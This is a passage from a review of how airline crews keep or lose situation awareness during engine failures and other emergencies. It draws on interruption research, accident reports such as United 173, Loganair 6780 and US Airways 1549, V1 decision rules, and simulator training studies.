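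Rankin and colleagues, like Dekker, would object to saying that these crews lost awareness, because the pilots were attending to what seemed most important to them. That fairly describes a crew absorbed in a locked thrust lever, but it leaves open who should have been thinking about the weather.

### Whether two pilots protect each other's awareness

An airliner has two pilots, so one could handle the failure while the other keeps track of the flight. The first officer over the Brenner is flying and looking at the navigation display throughout, and may still remember the plan to return to Munich if the captain forgets it. Endsley's definition of team awareness allows for this division of work, since each pilot needs only the knowledge their own job requires.

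The strongest evidence in favour comes from Man4Gen's first experiment, in which a bird strike left a four-engined airliner with one engine failed and two surging. In the better-rated half of the crews, the pilot monitoring explained their understanding of the situation about twice as often as in the other half, talked through problems aloud and rarely had to ask for information. In a statistical model of the ratings, the pilot monitoring's behaviour was the best predictor. There were only 18 recorded crew sessions and many kinds of remark to choose from, so some of the predictors may be due to chance. Expert raters may also favour crews that think aloud, because they can hear the crew's reasoning.

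In Burian and Barshi's reports, however, many of the flights effectively became "single-pilot operations", with one pilot absorbed in the problem and the other left with all the flying, navigation and communication. A pilot in that position has little attention to spare for comparing airports. In the reports of the missed altitude and the late descent, the division of work had broken down altogether because both pilots had been drawn into the fault. Airlines could prevent some of this with firm rules about who does what. But the NASA symposium panel in *Training for Emergencies* said that standard procedures left the captain to decide who would fly and who would run the checklist. That discussion is about two decades old, and airlines' rules vary.

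Even when the division holds, the pilots finish the handling phase knowing different things. Rankin and colleagues found that two pilots' accounts of the same event differed considerably, including in which risks they saw and what they thought should come first. They also asked each pilot to rate their own stress and their colleague's from 0 to 10, and scored accuracy as 10 minus the gap between one pilot's guess and the other's own rating. Pilots guessed less accurately in the more stressful phases, and least accurately about how far their colleague felt in control during the most stressful phase. A first officer who cannot tell that the captain is overloaded is less likely to offer information the captain is missing.

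So the captain will make the decision, but the first officer may have the knowledge it depends on. The first officer has to say it aloud, and the facts step of FOR-DEC is an occasion to do so. A crew that goes straight from the checklist to proposing a destination gets little benefit from having had someone watching the flight.

### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Trafton and Monk think most interruption research should generalize well because experimenters have used complex tasks, but they also say that experiments must test whether the memory for goals theory holds outside its original puzzle. Parts of the theory have good support in aviation. Investigators have blamed interrupted pre-flight checklists for several crashes. At Detroit, nobody set the flaps, a clear case of a suspended intention with no cue to bring it back. The missed crossing restriction in the NASA reports follows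 the same pattern. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, have since extended the theory to prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, such as asking for Munich's weather once the engine is secure.

The most directly useful finding comes from Cades, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, who gave people equal experience of a task but different numbers of interruptions. Only those who practised being interrupted got better at recovering. Burian and colleagues report that simulator instructors, short of time, often gave crews one malfunction after another and reset the simulator before the crew had seen any of them through to a landing. These crews repeatedly practise being interrupted but seldom practise recovering. None of these studies trained pilots to resume and then tested them with a failure, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

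The advice to rehearse is harder to apply in the cockpit. Trafton and Monk suggest taking two seconds at the start of an interruption to work out what to do next. A crew with a quiet failure in cruise can probably spare two seconds, but a crew that has just heard a bang on take-off should not try. The results on interruption length are the least certain to apply. The longest interruptions in these laboratory studies lasted about two minutes, the participants were not experts with thousands of hours of practice, and the interrupting task was unrelated to the one they returned to. An engine checklist takes longer, and the crew learns things from it that it needs for choosing a runway, so some of the time spent on it is also useful to the flight.

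## What accidents and incidents show

Accident investigators use flight data, voice recordings, wreckage and sometimes the crew's own recollections to try to reconstruct what the pilots believed. This evidence is messier than data from experiments, but it concerns pilots who were in real danger.

### Engine trouble followed by the wrong response

On 13 December 1994, a Jetstream 31, a small twin-turboprop airliner, was approaching Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina when an ignition light came on. A brief disturbance in the engine had triggered the light, but the captain concluded that the engine had failed, and then did not follow the procedures for flying on one engine or for recovering from a stall. The aircraft crashed, killing 15 of the 20 people on board.

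The FAA asked the aerospace industry to look for similar cases. A task group that included manufacturers, regulators, airlines and pilots spent two years on the question, and Flight Safety Foundation published its report as *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM+ICR)* (1999). The group estimated that about three accidents a year worldwide on flights with paying passengers or cargo followed a crew's wrong response to an engine problem that should have been harmless. About two more a year happened on training flights in which instructors simulated engine failures in real aircraft.

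Those figures cover the 1990s and don't show today's rate. Chen cites later statistics on a broader category, loss of control in flight, which was the leading cause of fatal accidents in commercial jets worldwide from 2004 to 2024. That category includes accidents in which the engines were working normally, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

By the late 1990s engines had become much more reliable, yet the rate per departure of accidents in which pilots mishandled an engine failure had hardly changed. Pilots therefore seemed to be mishandling a larger share of the failures that still occurred. Perhaps this was because so few had experienced one before, or because better engineering had removed the simple failures and left the confusing ones.

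For jets, the group analysed 79 events from 1959 to 1996, of which 34 were accidents.

| What happened | Events | Accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew abandoned the take-off, usually too late | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| The crew lost control of the aircraft | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| The crew shut down or throttled back the working engine | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Pilots picked the wrong engine in about a third of the events, but only two of those 27 ended in an accident, presumably because most crews found the mistake in time to use the good engine again. Loss of control was far deadlier. In some loss-of-control events, an engine or throttle had failed slowly and quietly while the autopilot compensated, until recovery was difficult. The pilots still believed both engines were producing thrust and had no conspicuous sign that this had changed.

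The abandoned take-offs usually began with a loud bang. Compressor surges accounted for 63 percent of all the jet events, and at high power a surge can sound like a shotgun fired ten feet away. In 27 of the 30 cases, the crew tried to stop at or above the speed beyond which it is normally safer to keep going. A pilot who believes a surge will stop the aircraft flying has misunderstood the situation. Training may have encouraged this mistake, because many simulators of the time left out the noise and vibration of the real failure.

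The group included only events in which the crew had responded badly, so its data cannot show how often crews respond well. Its members thought pilots recognized and handled the vast majority of engine faults properly. The group also knew much more about some events than others, and it based its conclusions mainly on the few that investigators had documented well.

### Three crews with a false picture

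United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8, ran out of fuel near Portland in December 1978. It had left Denver with 46,700 pounds of fuel for a trip that required 31,900, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. Trouble with the landing gear began at about 17:10, and half an hour later the captain described it by radio to the airline's maintenance staff. According to Code7700, a website for pilots that quotes the official report, he reported having about 7,000 pounds of fuel left and planned to hold for another 15 or 20 minutes.

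The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell- Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, puts the crash at about 18:15, so the 7,000 pounds of fuel had lasted little more than half an hour. If the crew had set off for the runway after 20 minutes, they would have had at most 15 minutes of flying left, which was tight but probably enough. At 17:40, then, the captain knew the fuel figure and had a plan that roughly fitted it. The figure and the plan both became outdated while the captain kept working on the gear and preparing the cabin. Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, covered in the next section, also ran out of fuel.

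The board's full report, NTSB (1979), attributes the captain's inattention to those two preoccupations. It lists as a contributing factor that the other two flight crew members either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or did not get their concern across to him. The board did not say which, though the remedies differ. A clearer indication of the time remaining would help crew members who do not see the danger, while those who see it but cannot convince the captain need practice in speaking up.

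The aircraft on Loganair flight 6780 had no serious fault. On 15 December 2014 the Saab 2000, a twin turboprop, was turning away from Sumburgh in Shetland because of bad weather when lightning struck it. The captain had already briefed the first officer on the risk of a lightning strike, according to Flight Safety Australia (2018). After the strike the captain pulled the nose up by hand, but the autopilot was still engaged with a target altitude of 2,000 feet and trimmed the nose down against the captain's pull. The aircraft climbed to 4,000 feet, then dived at up to 9,500 feet a minute. It came within 1,100 feet of the sea, about seven seconds away at that rate, before it began to climb. By chance, a fault in the computer that supplies airspeed and altitude data had disconnected the autopilot.

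The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded in its *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) that both pilots thought the autopilot was off. The captain may have assumed that a lightning strike would disconnect it and then mistaken the heavy controls for lightning damage. The pilots understood the weather and their position, but they were wrong about the autopilot from the start. The captain did not recall seeing or hearing the cautions displayed in the cockpit. The AAIB thought this was probably due to cognitive tunnelling, which Kinney calls attentional tunnelling.

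The captain had good reason to believe the autopilot had disconnected. Chen reports that the captain had 4,640 hours on the older Saab 340 and only 143 on the Saab 2000. In a simulator exercise for the 340, a lightning strike had knocked out the generators and the autopilot had disconnected. Of the 22 airliner types the AAIB surveyed, only the Saab 2000 had an autopilot that stayed on when a pilot pulled against it, could trim in the opposite direction, and stayed on when the pilot pressed the main trim switches.

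Loganair changed its procedure afterwards. Whenever the autopilot disconnects, even by itself, the pilot flying now presses the disconnect button and announces it, and the pilot monitoring checks the indication. If the pilot flying wrongly believes the autopilot has disconnected, pressing the button switches it off.

TransAsia Airways flight 235, an ATR 72 twin-turboprop, took off from Taipei's Songshan airport in good weather on 4 February 2015. During the climb, a fault probably caused by poor soldering feathered the propeller of engine 2, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so that the engine stopped providing thrust. The pilot flying reduced power on engine 1, which was working, and then shut it down. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Keelung River, killing 43 of the 58 people on board.

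The Aviation Safety Council's *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the official Taiwanese report, attributes the shutdown to the pilot flying's confusion about which engine had failed and how, which again points to mistaken awareness. The crew had skipped the procedure for identifying the failure. International Business Times' *TransAsia Flight 235 Crash* quotes the pilot exclaiming "Wow, pulled back wrong throttle" seconds before the crash, which would also fit a pilot who knew which engine had failed but grabbed the wrong lever. The 1999 task group counted both errors under the same heading, but explaining the failure better to the pilot would prevent only the first.

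The crew also lacked some knowledge from the start. The automatic system that handles an engine failure on take-off had not armed properly on the runway, and the airline had no clear rule that crews should stop if this happened. The same kind of fault had occurred twice on earlier flights, and Flight Safety Foundation notes that the airline had not told its pilots enough about it. The Council also found that one of the captains on board had shown persistent weaknesses in engine-failure training, and that the pilot flying did not make proper use of what the pilot monitoring said. Part of the cause was therefore poor skill and cooperation, which Endsley's model separates from awareness.

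### Two crews that rebuilt their picture

US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds at about 2,800 feet on 15 January 2009, during a routine climb from LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all their thrust, and nearly everything the crew had planned for the rest of the flight became irrelevant at once. But their knowledge of where they were was still good because it was only minutes old.

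The captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike. According to Chen's account, which draws on the official investigation, the captain first told the controller that they were turning back to LaGuardia, then ruled that out, considered Teterboro airport in New Jersey and ruled that out too. The aircraft was too low and sinking too fast to reach either. It landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

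The crew's training covered only part of this. Crews usually practised a double engine failure at around 25,000 feet, with time to complete the checklist, and the scenario always let them restart at least one engine. The crew had covered landing on water only in the classroom. The checklist called for about 300 knots to restart an engine, but the aircraft could reach only 214. The captain switched on the ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, then skipped the speed step and looked for somewhere to land.

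This captain first planned to go back, the obvious choice, but dropped that plan within a minute or so, when he compared it with the aircraft's height. The captain of United 173 had a workable plan but did not check it against the fuel. Both captains were experienced, and the United crew had far more time. The lack of time may even have helped the captain over New York, because nothing could take priority over deciding where to land, and he had little time to forget anything.

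The crew of Qantas flight 32 had a lot of time to deal with their emergency. On 4 November 2010, an engine of their four-engined Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines in the wing. Dozens of things the crew knew about how the aircraft worked were suddenly no longer true, and the display showed a long series of fault messages, some of them hard to reconcile. The pilots held near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. They then calculated that the heavy aircraft, with its damaged brakes, could stop on the runway with about 100 metres to spare. It landed safely.

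Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two, which made it easier for some to handle messages while others thought about the landing. The airport also stayed within reach while they worked. Few crews have either advantage, so the flight shows that pilots can regain their understanding of a situation after losing much of it, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary crew would do so.

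### Two incidents through three models

Chen applied three models to the official accounts of both Loganair 6780 and US Airways 1549: Landman's model of startle and surprise, Neisser's perceptual cycle and Endsley's three levels. Chen chose these flights because they seemed to involve different kinds of thinking and because both crews saved the aircraft.

In the startle and surprise model, the Loganair captain was using a frame from the Saab 340, in which lightning disconnects the autopilot, and stress kept the captain from replacing it. Chen lists several possible sources of that stress: the controller had told the crew that lightning had hit an antenna at the airport, the captain had just discussed a strike in the briefing, the flash and bang were startling, and the aircraft would not respond. On this account, the briefing prepared the crew but may also have made them more tense. That is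 a guess, since nobody measured the captain's stress. The briefing could equally have done harm by making damage the first explanation that came to mind.

Neisser's perceptual cycle better explains how the mistake sustained itself. The captain expected the autopilot to be off and so flew by hand. This produced heavy control forces, which seemed to confirm that lightning had damaged the controls. That gave the captain a reason to concentrate on the controls and ignore the cautions. However, the model does not account for stress, which Chen considers a weakness.

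In terms of Endsley's model, the captain missed the cautions at Level 1 and mistook the heavy controls for a malfunction at Level 2. Most of the captain's attention was on the control column, which left little for the display that would have corrected the error. But the model does not explain how a person replaces a schema that turns out to be wrong.

Endsley's model is the most informative of the three for the Hudson landing. The captain perceived the loss of thrust, understood that the usual checklist would not work at that height, and projected what would happen at LaGuardia, at Teterboro and on the river. The choice of landing place came directly from comparing these Level 3 projections. In the startle and surprise model, the captain switched quickly from a normal climb to dealing with a double engine failure because experience kept stress in check. The perceptual cycle describes how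 the captain looked for the next option after rejecting each airport, but it does not explain why this captain found a suitable schema and the Loganair captain did not. Chen suggests that experience on the aircraft type made the difference, as the Hudson captain had 4,765 hours on the A320 and the Loganair captain had 143 on the Saab 2000.

All three models fit both incidents, so neither incident favors one model over another. The models would also have fitted if the captain had frozen over New York, because they could have explained the failure by stress, a wrong schema or poor projection. Chen's comparison is more useful for deciding where to look for a remedy. If reframing failed, an instructor would try to interrupt the stress, perhaps with a reset. If a pilot kept reading events as confirmation of a false expectation, the instructor would vary the training so that lightning did not always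 come with a disconnected autopilot. Chen recommends this kind of variety because pilots who always meet two unrelated events together may learn to expect one when the other occurs.

### What investigators can infer about a pilot's mind

Chen describes the inferences about the two captains' thoughts as "plausible reconstructions rather than psychological conclusions". Official investigators are often just as careful. The AAIB wrote that the Loganair captain's actions "appear to have been instinctive" and "may have been based on" an assumption about the autopilot. The recorded data show how hard the captain pulled and when, but not why. The captain did not remember the cautions, which could mean either never noticing them or noticing and then forgetting them.

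This makes some kinds of damage easier to find than others. Mistaken awareness shows up in actions, such as pulling against an autopilot or shutting down a good engine. Outdated awareness shows up when a crew follows a figure or plan that the flight data contradict. A forgotten fact usually leaves no evidence, because nobody mentions it for the recorder to pick up. None of the cases here is a clear example of forgetting, but it may still be common in emergencies.

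Investigators also know how the flight ended. Half an hour of fuel over Portland looks alarming to anyone who knows that the tanks ran dry, and Dekker objects to this hindsight in findings of "lost" awareness. The Aviation Safety Council guarded against it in one respect. TransAsia's crew had skipped the required briefing before take-off, and the Council judged that this left them less mentally prepared for an engine problem. It listed the omission as a risk, its category for factors that it cannot clearly show played a part, rather than as a probable cause.

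The Loganair captain, by contrast, gave a briefing on the very event that followed and still misunderstood it. Neither flight can show whether briefings protect awareness. That would require knowing how often crews who brief, and crews who don't, handle a failure well, and airlines have little reason to write long reports about failures that caused no trouble. Famous recoveries such as US Airways 1549 create the opposite bias, because people study them precisely because they ended well.

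### Investigations still open

South Korean investigators had not settled the cause of the Jeju Air flight 2216 crash by late summer 2026. The Boeing 737 landed on its belly at Muan on 29 December 2024 and hit an embankment, and 179 of the 181 people on board died. According to SBS News' *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash*, the official preliminary report of January 2025 placed the aircraft at 498 feet and about 1.1 nautical miles from the runway when the flight recorders stopped. The recorders therefore captured neither the landing nor what the pilots said during it.

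The investigation board wrote a further update in July 2025 but withheld it after victims' families objected that it seemed to blame the pilots without examining other factors. The Filipino Times reported that journalists obtained copies and that the pilots' union called the update misleading. Its account of how the crew handled the engines is therefore not an official finding. *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026) reported that the police were still waiting for the board's conclusions in August 2026.

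In June 2026, Indian authorities were also still investigating the crash of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, a year earlier. Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB* (2026) reported that the engine maker had just submitted its examination of the engines and that the final report was expected within about two months. Investigators had not yet established what the pilots did in either crash, so assigning either to one of the four kinds of damage would mean guessing what the pilots believed.

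## Which plans survive an emergency

The captain of US Airways 1549 planned to return to LaGuardia but gave up the idea within about a minute because the aircraft was too low. The captain of United 173 had a workable plan to land at Portland but was still circling when it was too late to carry it out. Airline crews normally have a plan because their training encourages them to decide as much as they can before anything goes wrong. Whether the plan helps in an emergency depends on what they decided, how long ago they decided it, and whether they notice when it no longer fits the situation.

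### Three kinds of preparation

Crews make some decisions in advance as rules, which tie a specific event to a specific action. The best known uses V1, a speed the crew calculates for each take-off. If an engine fails below V1, the crew stops, and if it fails above V1, the crew continues the take-off. Memorised checklist items are also rules, covering the few steps pilots must take before they have time to open a checklist, such as lowering the nose in a stall. Much of the engine-failure briefing before take-off also consists of rules, as the pilots agree aloud what each will do if an engine fails.

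A plan B is a choice of airport, such as Naples if Rome closes or Munich if something breaks soon after departure. It often doesn't specify exactly which events call for it.

A captain who has general knowledge of the surroundings, such as that storms are building north of the Alps and that Verona lies beyond the high ground, is a little prepared for almost any event but still has to decide what to do.

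| Preparation | On the Munich flight | How long it stays good | What is left to do in the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Stop below V1, take off above it | Seconds | Recognize the event and act |
| Plan B | Return to Munich | Minutes, perhaps an hour | Check that it still fits |
| General knowledge | Storms to the north, high ground until Verona | Anything from a minute to years | Choose an airport |

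Following a rule leaves a crew the least to do under pressure, but it depends most on the emergency unfolding as expected. General knowledge is the most likely to stay useful when the emergency doesn't, but a crew with nothing else has the most to work out.

### Keeping a plan B valid

Zhang and colleagues interviewed eight pilots, who averaged about 10,300 flying hours, to learn how pilots maintain a plan B. Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth was a former fighter pilot who test-flies passenger aircraft. Each described one especially difficult diversion, or a simulator exercise if they had never diverted. The interviewers sketched a timeline of the story, asked the pilot to correct it, and then asked what information the pilot had used and what their goals had been.

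The pilots tried to maximize the time available for a decision and minimize the time they needed to make it. Before takeoff, they loaded extra fuel if the forecast for the destination was poor, which gave them more time in the air. They also chose an alternate airport so that they could act quickly if they needed it. In flight they kept track of what was around them, and one pilot said, "If I know where I am, I can be where I want." They also kept checking that the alternate would still work.

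Zhang and colleagues call these goals proactive, in contrast to reactive goals such as choosing the best airport once something has gone wrong. Pilots pursue both at the same time and keep looking ahead after the emergency begins. Over the Brenner, for example, the captain could compare Munich with Verona while the first officer flies a heading that keeps both airports within reach.

One of the eight had been flying to Hamburg, with Hanover as the planned alternate, but landed at an airport along the route instead. The pilot reasoned that half of Hamburg's traffic might also go to Hanover, and that waiting to land there could use up the fuel needed to go anywhere else. Hanover was open, and a check of its weather and runways would have found nothing wrong with the plan. But many flights to the same city may have the same alternate, so an event that makes one crew need it makes the others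 need it too.

The pilots said that when time is short, they mostly just check whether the first available option is feasible. This fits the recognition-primed decision model, a well-known account of how experts decide. In this model, experts think of one option that suits the situation, imagine carrying it out, and look for another only if they find a flaw. That first option is often the plan B. A good plan B therefore saves time, but pilots may settle on a bad one before they think of a better airport.

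In the interviews, careful pilots described after the event what they aim to do, so their accounts do not show how often a pilot on an uneventful flight actually checks the weather at the alternate. All eight pilots mentioned FOR-DEC without prompting, which suggests that their training had shaped how they described their decisions.

### What has to be true for a plan to help

The case for planning ahead is that pilots think better in a quiet cockpit than in a busy one, so they should do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand. For this to work, several things have to be true when the emergency comes:

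- The crew still remembers the plan.
- The event is one that the plan covers.
- The situation has not moved on since the crew made the plan.
- The crew recognizes the event as the one that calls for the plan.
- If the plan does not fit, the crew drops it.

A plan made before an emergency helps if it covers the event and is still current, and if the crew remembers it and recognizes the event. As an illustration, if each of these four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

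In 19 percent of emergencies, the plan does not cover the event or is out of date. If the crew turns to a bad plan as often as to a good one, 81 percent of the time, and then notices the problem nine times out of ten, the plan misleads the crew in about 1.5 percent of emergencies. If the crew notices only half the time, the figure rises to nearly 8 percent. In the rest of the 19 percent, the crew chooses an airport from scratch, as it would have without a plan.

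On these assumptions, planning does far more good than harm, and the harm depends mainly on how readily the crew drops a plan that does not fit. The assumptions simplify real emergencies, in which a crew under stress may forget, misread the event and cling to a bad plan on the same flight.

The premise about memory has only indirect support. The interruption experiments showed that people lose track of a suspended intention unless something reminds them of it, but those interruptions were much shorter than an engine checklist. Pilots can also know a procedure and fail to carry it out. Schroeder and colleagues trained pilots to recover from stalls. On the first attempt, 73 percent followed the correct procedure, and training continued until all were proficient. When a sudden tailwind later caused an unexpected stall in the same experiment, only 22 percent followed the procedure.

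### V1, a rule that has to hold for seconds

*Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, an accident case study in SKYbrary, defines V1 as the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway, and the earliest point from which the crew can safely continue with a failed engine. The pilot must have started to stop by V1, so the decision to stop has to be made before then. US certification rules, quoted by Code7700, therefore require the manufacturer to allow for the time between the engine failing and the pilot's first action, such as braking or reducing thrust.

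An invented example shows how little room there is for delay. A jet on a 2,200-metre runway accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Its V1 is 70 metres per second, or 136 knots. The brakes and other devices take two seconds to work fully, during which the aircraft rolls on at a steady speed. The distance needed to reach a speed v, or to stop from it, is v² divided by twice the acceleration or deceleration.

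| | Pilot begins to stop at V1 | Pilot begins to stop 10 knots later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 70 m/s | 75 m/s |
| Distance to reach that speed | 1,225 m | 1,406 m |
| Rolled before the brakes work fully | 140 m | 150 m |
| Braking distance | 817 m | 938 m |
| Total | 2,182 m | 2,494 m |

The pilot who acts late needs almost 300 metres more than the runway has, and runs off the end at about 82 knots. Gaining the extra 10 knots takes two and a half seconds, which is too short for any crew to weigh runway length against speed. The airline pilots in the unexpected stall described earlier took 4.1 seconds just to respond, though the experimenters had also distracted them.

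Pilots who lose an engine during take-off do not have to work out whether they have enough runway to stop or continue, because planners have already done the calculations for both. According to SKYbrary, the calculated take-off distance on a dry runway must be long enough for the aircraft to reach 35 feet after an engine failure that the crew recognizes at V1. If 115 percent of the normal distance with all engines working is longer, planners use that instead. A crew that continues above V1 relies on these calculations.

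The V1 rule satisfies most of the premises almost automatically. The pilots work out V1 shortly before departure, and the pilot monitoring calls it out as the aircraft reaches it, so nobody has to remember it. The aircraft's weight, the runway and the wind have usually changed little since the calculation, and if they have changed more, the crew can recalculate before starting to roll. In the example, the aircraft takes 35 seconds to reach V1, and a few minutes into the flight the rule no longer applies, so a pilot can't follow it by mistake over the Brenner. The plan "Return to Munich" has no expiry time, so a captain could still act on it after the storms had arrived.

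A rule can also last longer if planners design it for the worst case. The driftdown plan for the Alps, described in the first section, assumes that the engine fails at the worst possible point, so it still works if the engine fails elsewhere. But the crew may fly a more cautious route than necessary.

### Take-offs rejected after V1

Crews still reject take-offs after V1. In the engine-trouble events that the 1999 industry task group collected, 27 of the 30 crews that abandoned a take-off did so at or above that speed. They knew the rule against doing so and had heard the speed called, but had difficulty deciding whether the rule applied to the event.

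A pilot above V1 should normally stop only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly, and has a second or two to judge this from a noise or a shudder. *Rejecting A Takeoff After V1…why Does It (still) Happen?*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, began with a Dutch analysis of such cases. The original poster wrote that most accidents after rejected take-offs did not involve engine trouble. Simulator sessions, however, often present a rejected take-off as a response to an engine problem, so pilots may be less ready to recognize other problems and may misinterpret them. The poster thought crews could still make far fewer unnecessary rejections above V1.

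Albright (2019), a former Boeing 747 pilot, cites Kalitta flight 207, whose captain abandoned a take-off a few seconds after V1 and then carried out the stop badly. Albright explains that even a small bird can cause an enormous noise when an engine swallows it, and that a surprised pilot may stop although the engines are running well. The captain's plan was still current and covered the event, but the bang did not resemble the engine failures that pilots practise.

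A decade after the task group's report, the FAA (2009) found that most simulator training still left out loud noise and heavy vibration, and warned that this could make a wrong response more likely. Instructors mostly presented a complete and rapid loss of thrust, which is probably the hardest failure to control but not necessarily the most common.

A spoken briefing seems to help some crews. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* describes the take-off of a heavy jet whose left engine began to vibrate strongly and lost much of its power. The pilot flying had said in the briefing that he would continue in such a situation, and did. The other pilot reached the same conclusion at that moment and shouted "Go!" The aircraft climbed slowly but under control. Unlike in the standard exercise, the engine had not failed completely, but the agreed action still applied.

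In an accident described in *Engine Failure at Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, the crew had given no such briefing. When the engine failed, the captain, who had been monitoring, suddenly took control from the first officer and raised the nose too high for the remaining thrust, so the aircraft stalled. The swap also upset the division of tasks. The first officer had been calling for the captain to retract the landing gear, which slows an aircraft considerably when extended. After taking control, the captain should have called for this but did not. Even if both pilots had known what to do after an engine failure, they would still have needed to agree on who would do it.

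Neither case proves that briefings work. One crew briefed and did well and the other did not brief and crashed, but the two flights also differed in many other ways. SKYbrary's case study of the TransAsia crash attributes the crew's lack of preparation to the missing briefing more confidently than the Taiwanese investigators did.

A rule can also require pilots to wait. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1*, the industry learned decades ago that pilots who reach for the throttles and fuel levers during an engine failure on take-off are prone to mistakes. Pilots who scan their instruments quickly under time pressure also read them less accurately. A crew that has agreed to leave the levers alone until the aircraft is safely climbing has more time to identify the failed engine. The TransAsia pilot, who reduced power on the working engine, needed that time.

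### Events that the plan does not cover

Even well-rehearsed crews meet emergencies that differ from the rehearsal. McKinney and Davis asked experienced pilots to rate a series of US Air Force accident reports. They separated malfunctions that the pilots involved had practised as a whole from those that arose within a wider, unfamiliar emergency and so were only partly practised. Pilots made their best decisions in the fully practised events, and pilots with more flying hours did better only in those events. Experienced pilots tended to make mistakes in choosing an action, and less experienced ones in evaluating the situation.

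Backup plans also help mainly in the kind of emergency they were made for. In Zhang and colleagues' later diversion experiment, pilots used their prepared plans mostly when a passenger fell ill, the sort of urgent event they had prepared for.

When no procedure fits, pilots fall back on more general knowledge. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 US airline pilots for the FAA. The pilots said that if a checklist was missing, incomplete or wrong, they adapted a procedure they knew, worked from their knowledge of the aircraft's systems, or drew on a similar event in their past. One pilot, who had experienced an electrical fire before, identified another as the source of some smoke.

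These pilots named system failures, including engine failures, among the most surprising events, although they rehearse engine failures more than any other emergency. They also said they generally handled unexpected events well. Cruit and colleagues stress that they recorded what pilots said and did not measure their flying, and pilots in simulators have often done worse than these answers suggest.

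Crews also leave procedures unfinished. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, point out that neither the Hudson crew nor the Qantas 32 crew completed every procedure. The Hudson crew had about three minutes, but the Qantas crew was not short of time and still chose not to complete them all. Both crews used their knowledge of how the aircraft worked to decide which steps still mattered.

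### Recognizing a practised failure in a new form

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether pilots could apply their training to an emergency that did not begin as it does in training. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic simulator. Each faced an aerodynamic stall, a windshear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off.

All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form used in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies arose in circumstances they had not practised, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Their responses also varied much more from pilot to pilot, and some did not recognize what was happening. Geven attributed this to training that leaves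 out practice at recognizing an emergency in its different forms. "People don't just have these recognition skills," he said.

This headline result combines the three events, so it does not show whether performance suffered as much in the engine failure, where pilots had V1 to guide them, as in the stall. The flights along Lake Wakatipu, which *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* presents as an extension of Casner's experiment, examined engine failure separately, and the pilots crashed only when it came without warning. But those pilots were gliding and had to find a field, so no single rule could have told them where to go.

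The 747 experiment may also exaggerate the difficulty. The second pilot in the cockpit was working with the experimenters and did only what the participant asked. On a real flight, a colleague would probably have called out the problem or suggested a response. The experimenters also told the pilots they were not assessing individual skill, which may have made some try less hard.

Landman led an experiment, published in 2018, on whether different practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which most of them knew only slightly. All practised for about half an hour, on 14 runs with either an engine failure or a rudder failure.

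For half the pilots, the experimenters varied the time and side of the failure, the wind and the order of the exercises. Before each new pair of runs, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong. The other ten knew what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same exercises in blocks. Both groups had the same number of engine and rudder failures.

All the pilots then flew a circuit in a crosswind at a different airport, where they had to clear a line of trees after take-off. On take-off, the right engine's power gradually fell to 40 percent. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the controls could no longer balance the uneven thrust, so a pilot who added power on the good engine during the landing would make the imbalance worse. Nobody had practised landing in this condition.

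| | Varied practice | Repeated practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Power on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage spent using uneven power to steer | 46% | 18% |
| Own rating of how well they understood the failures (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The pilots with varied practice took 22 seconds on average to identify the engine failure and the others took 20.5, a difference that could easily be chance. They did no better than the others in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither group had practised. Varied practice therefore did not make them generally good at handling surprises. It seems to have taught them how uneven thrust, speed and the controls affect one another, and they could use this knowledge in a situation for which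 they had no procedure.

Their session was harder, though, and they took longer to work out what had failed. The test took place during the same simulator visit, with only ten pilots in each group, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until a pilot's next real emergency. The pilots also had to land an aircraft that was hard to control, which is a different skill from choosing an airport. A similar exercise for diversions might vary the weather, the failure and the phase of flight, so that crews did not learn to associate an engine failure with one familiar airport.

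### Holding to a plan too long

Pilots who remember their plan and recognize the event can still fail to drop the plan when it no longer fits the situation. Accident researchers call this plan continuation error. Reminding the crew of its plan would make the error worse.

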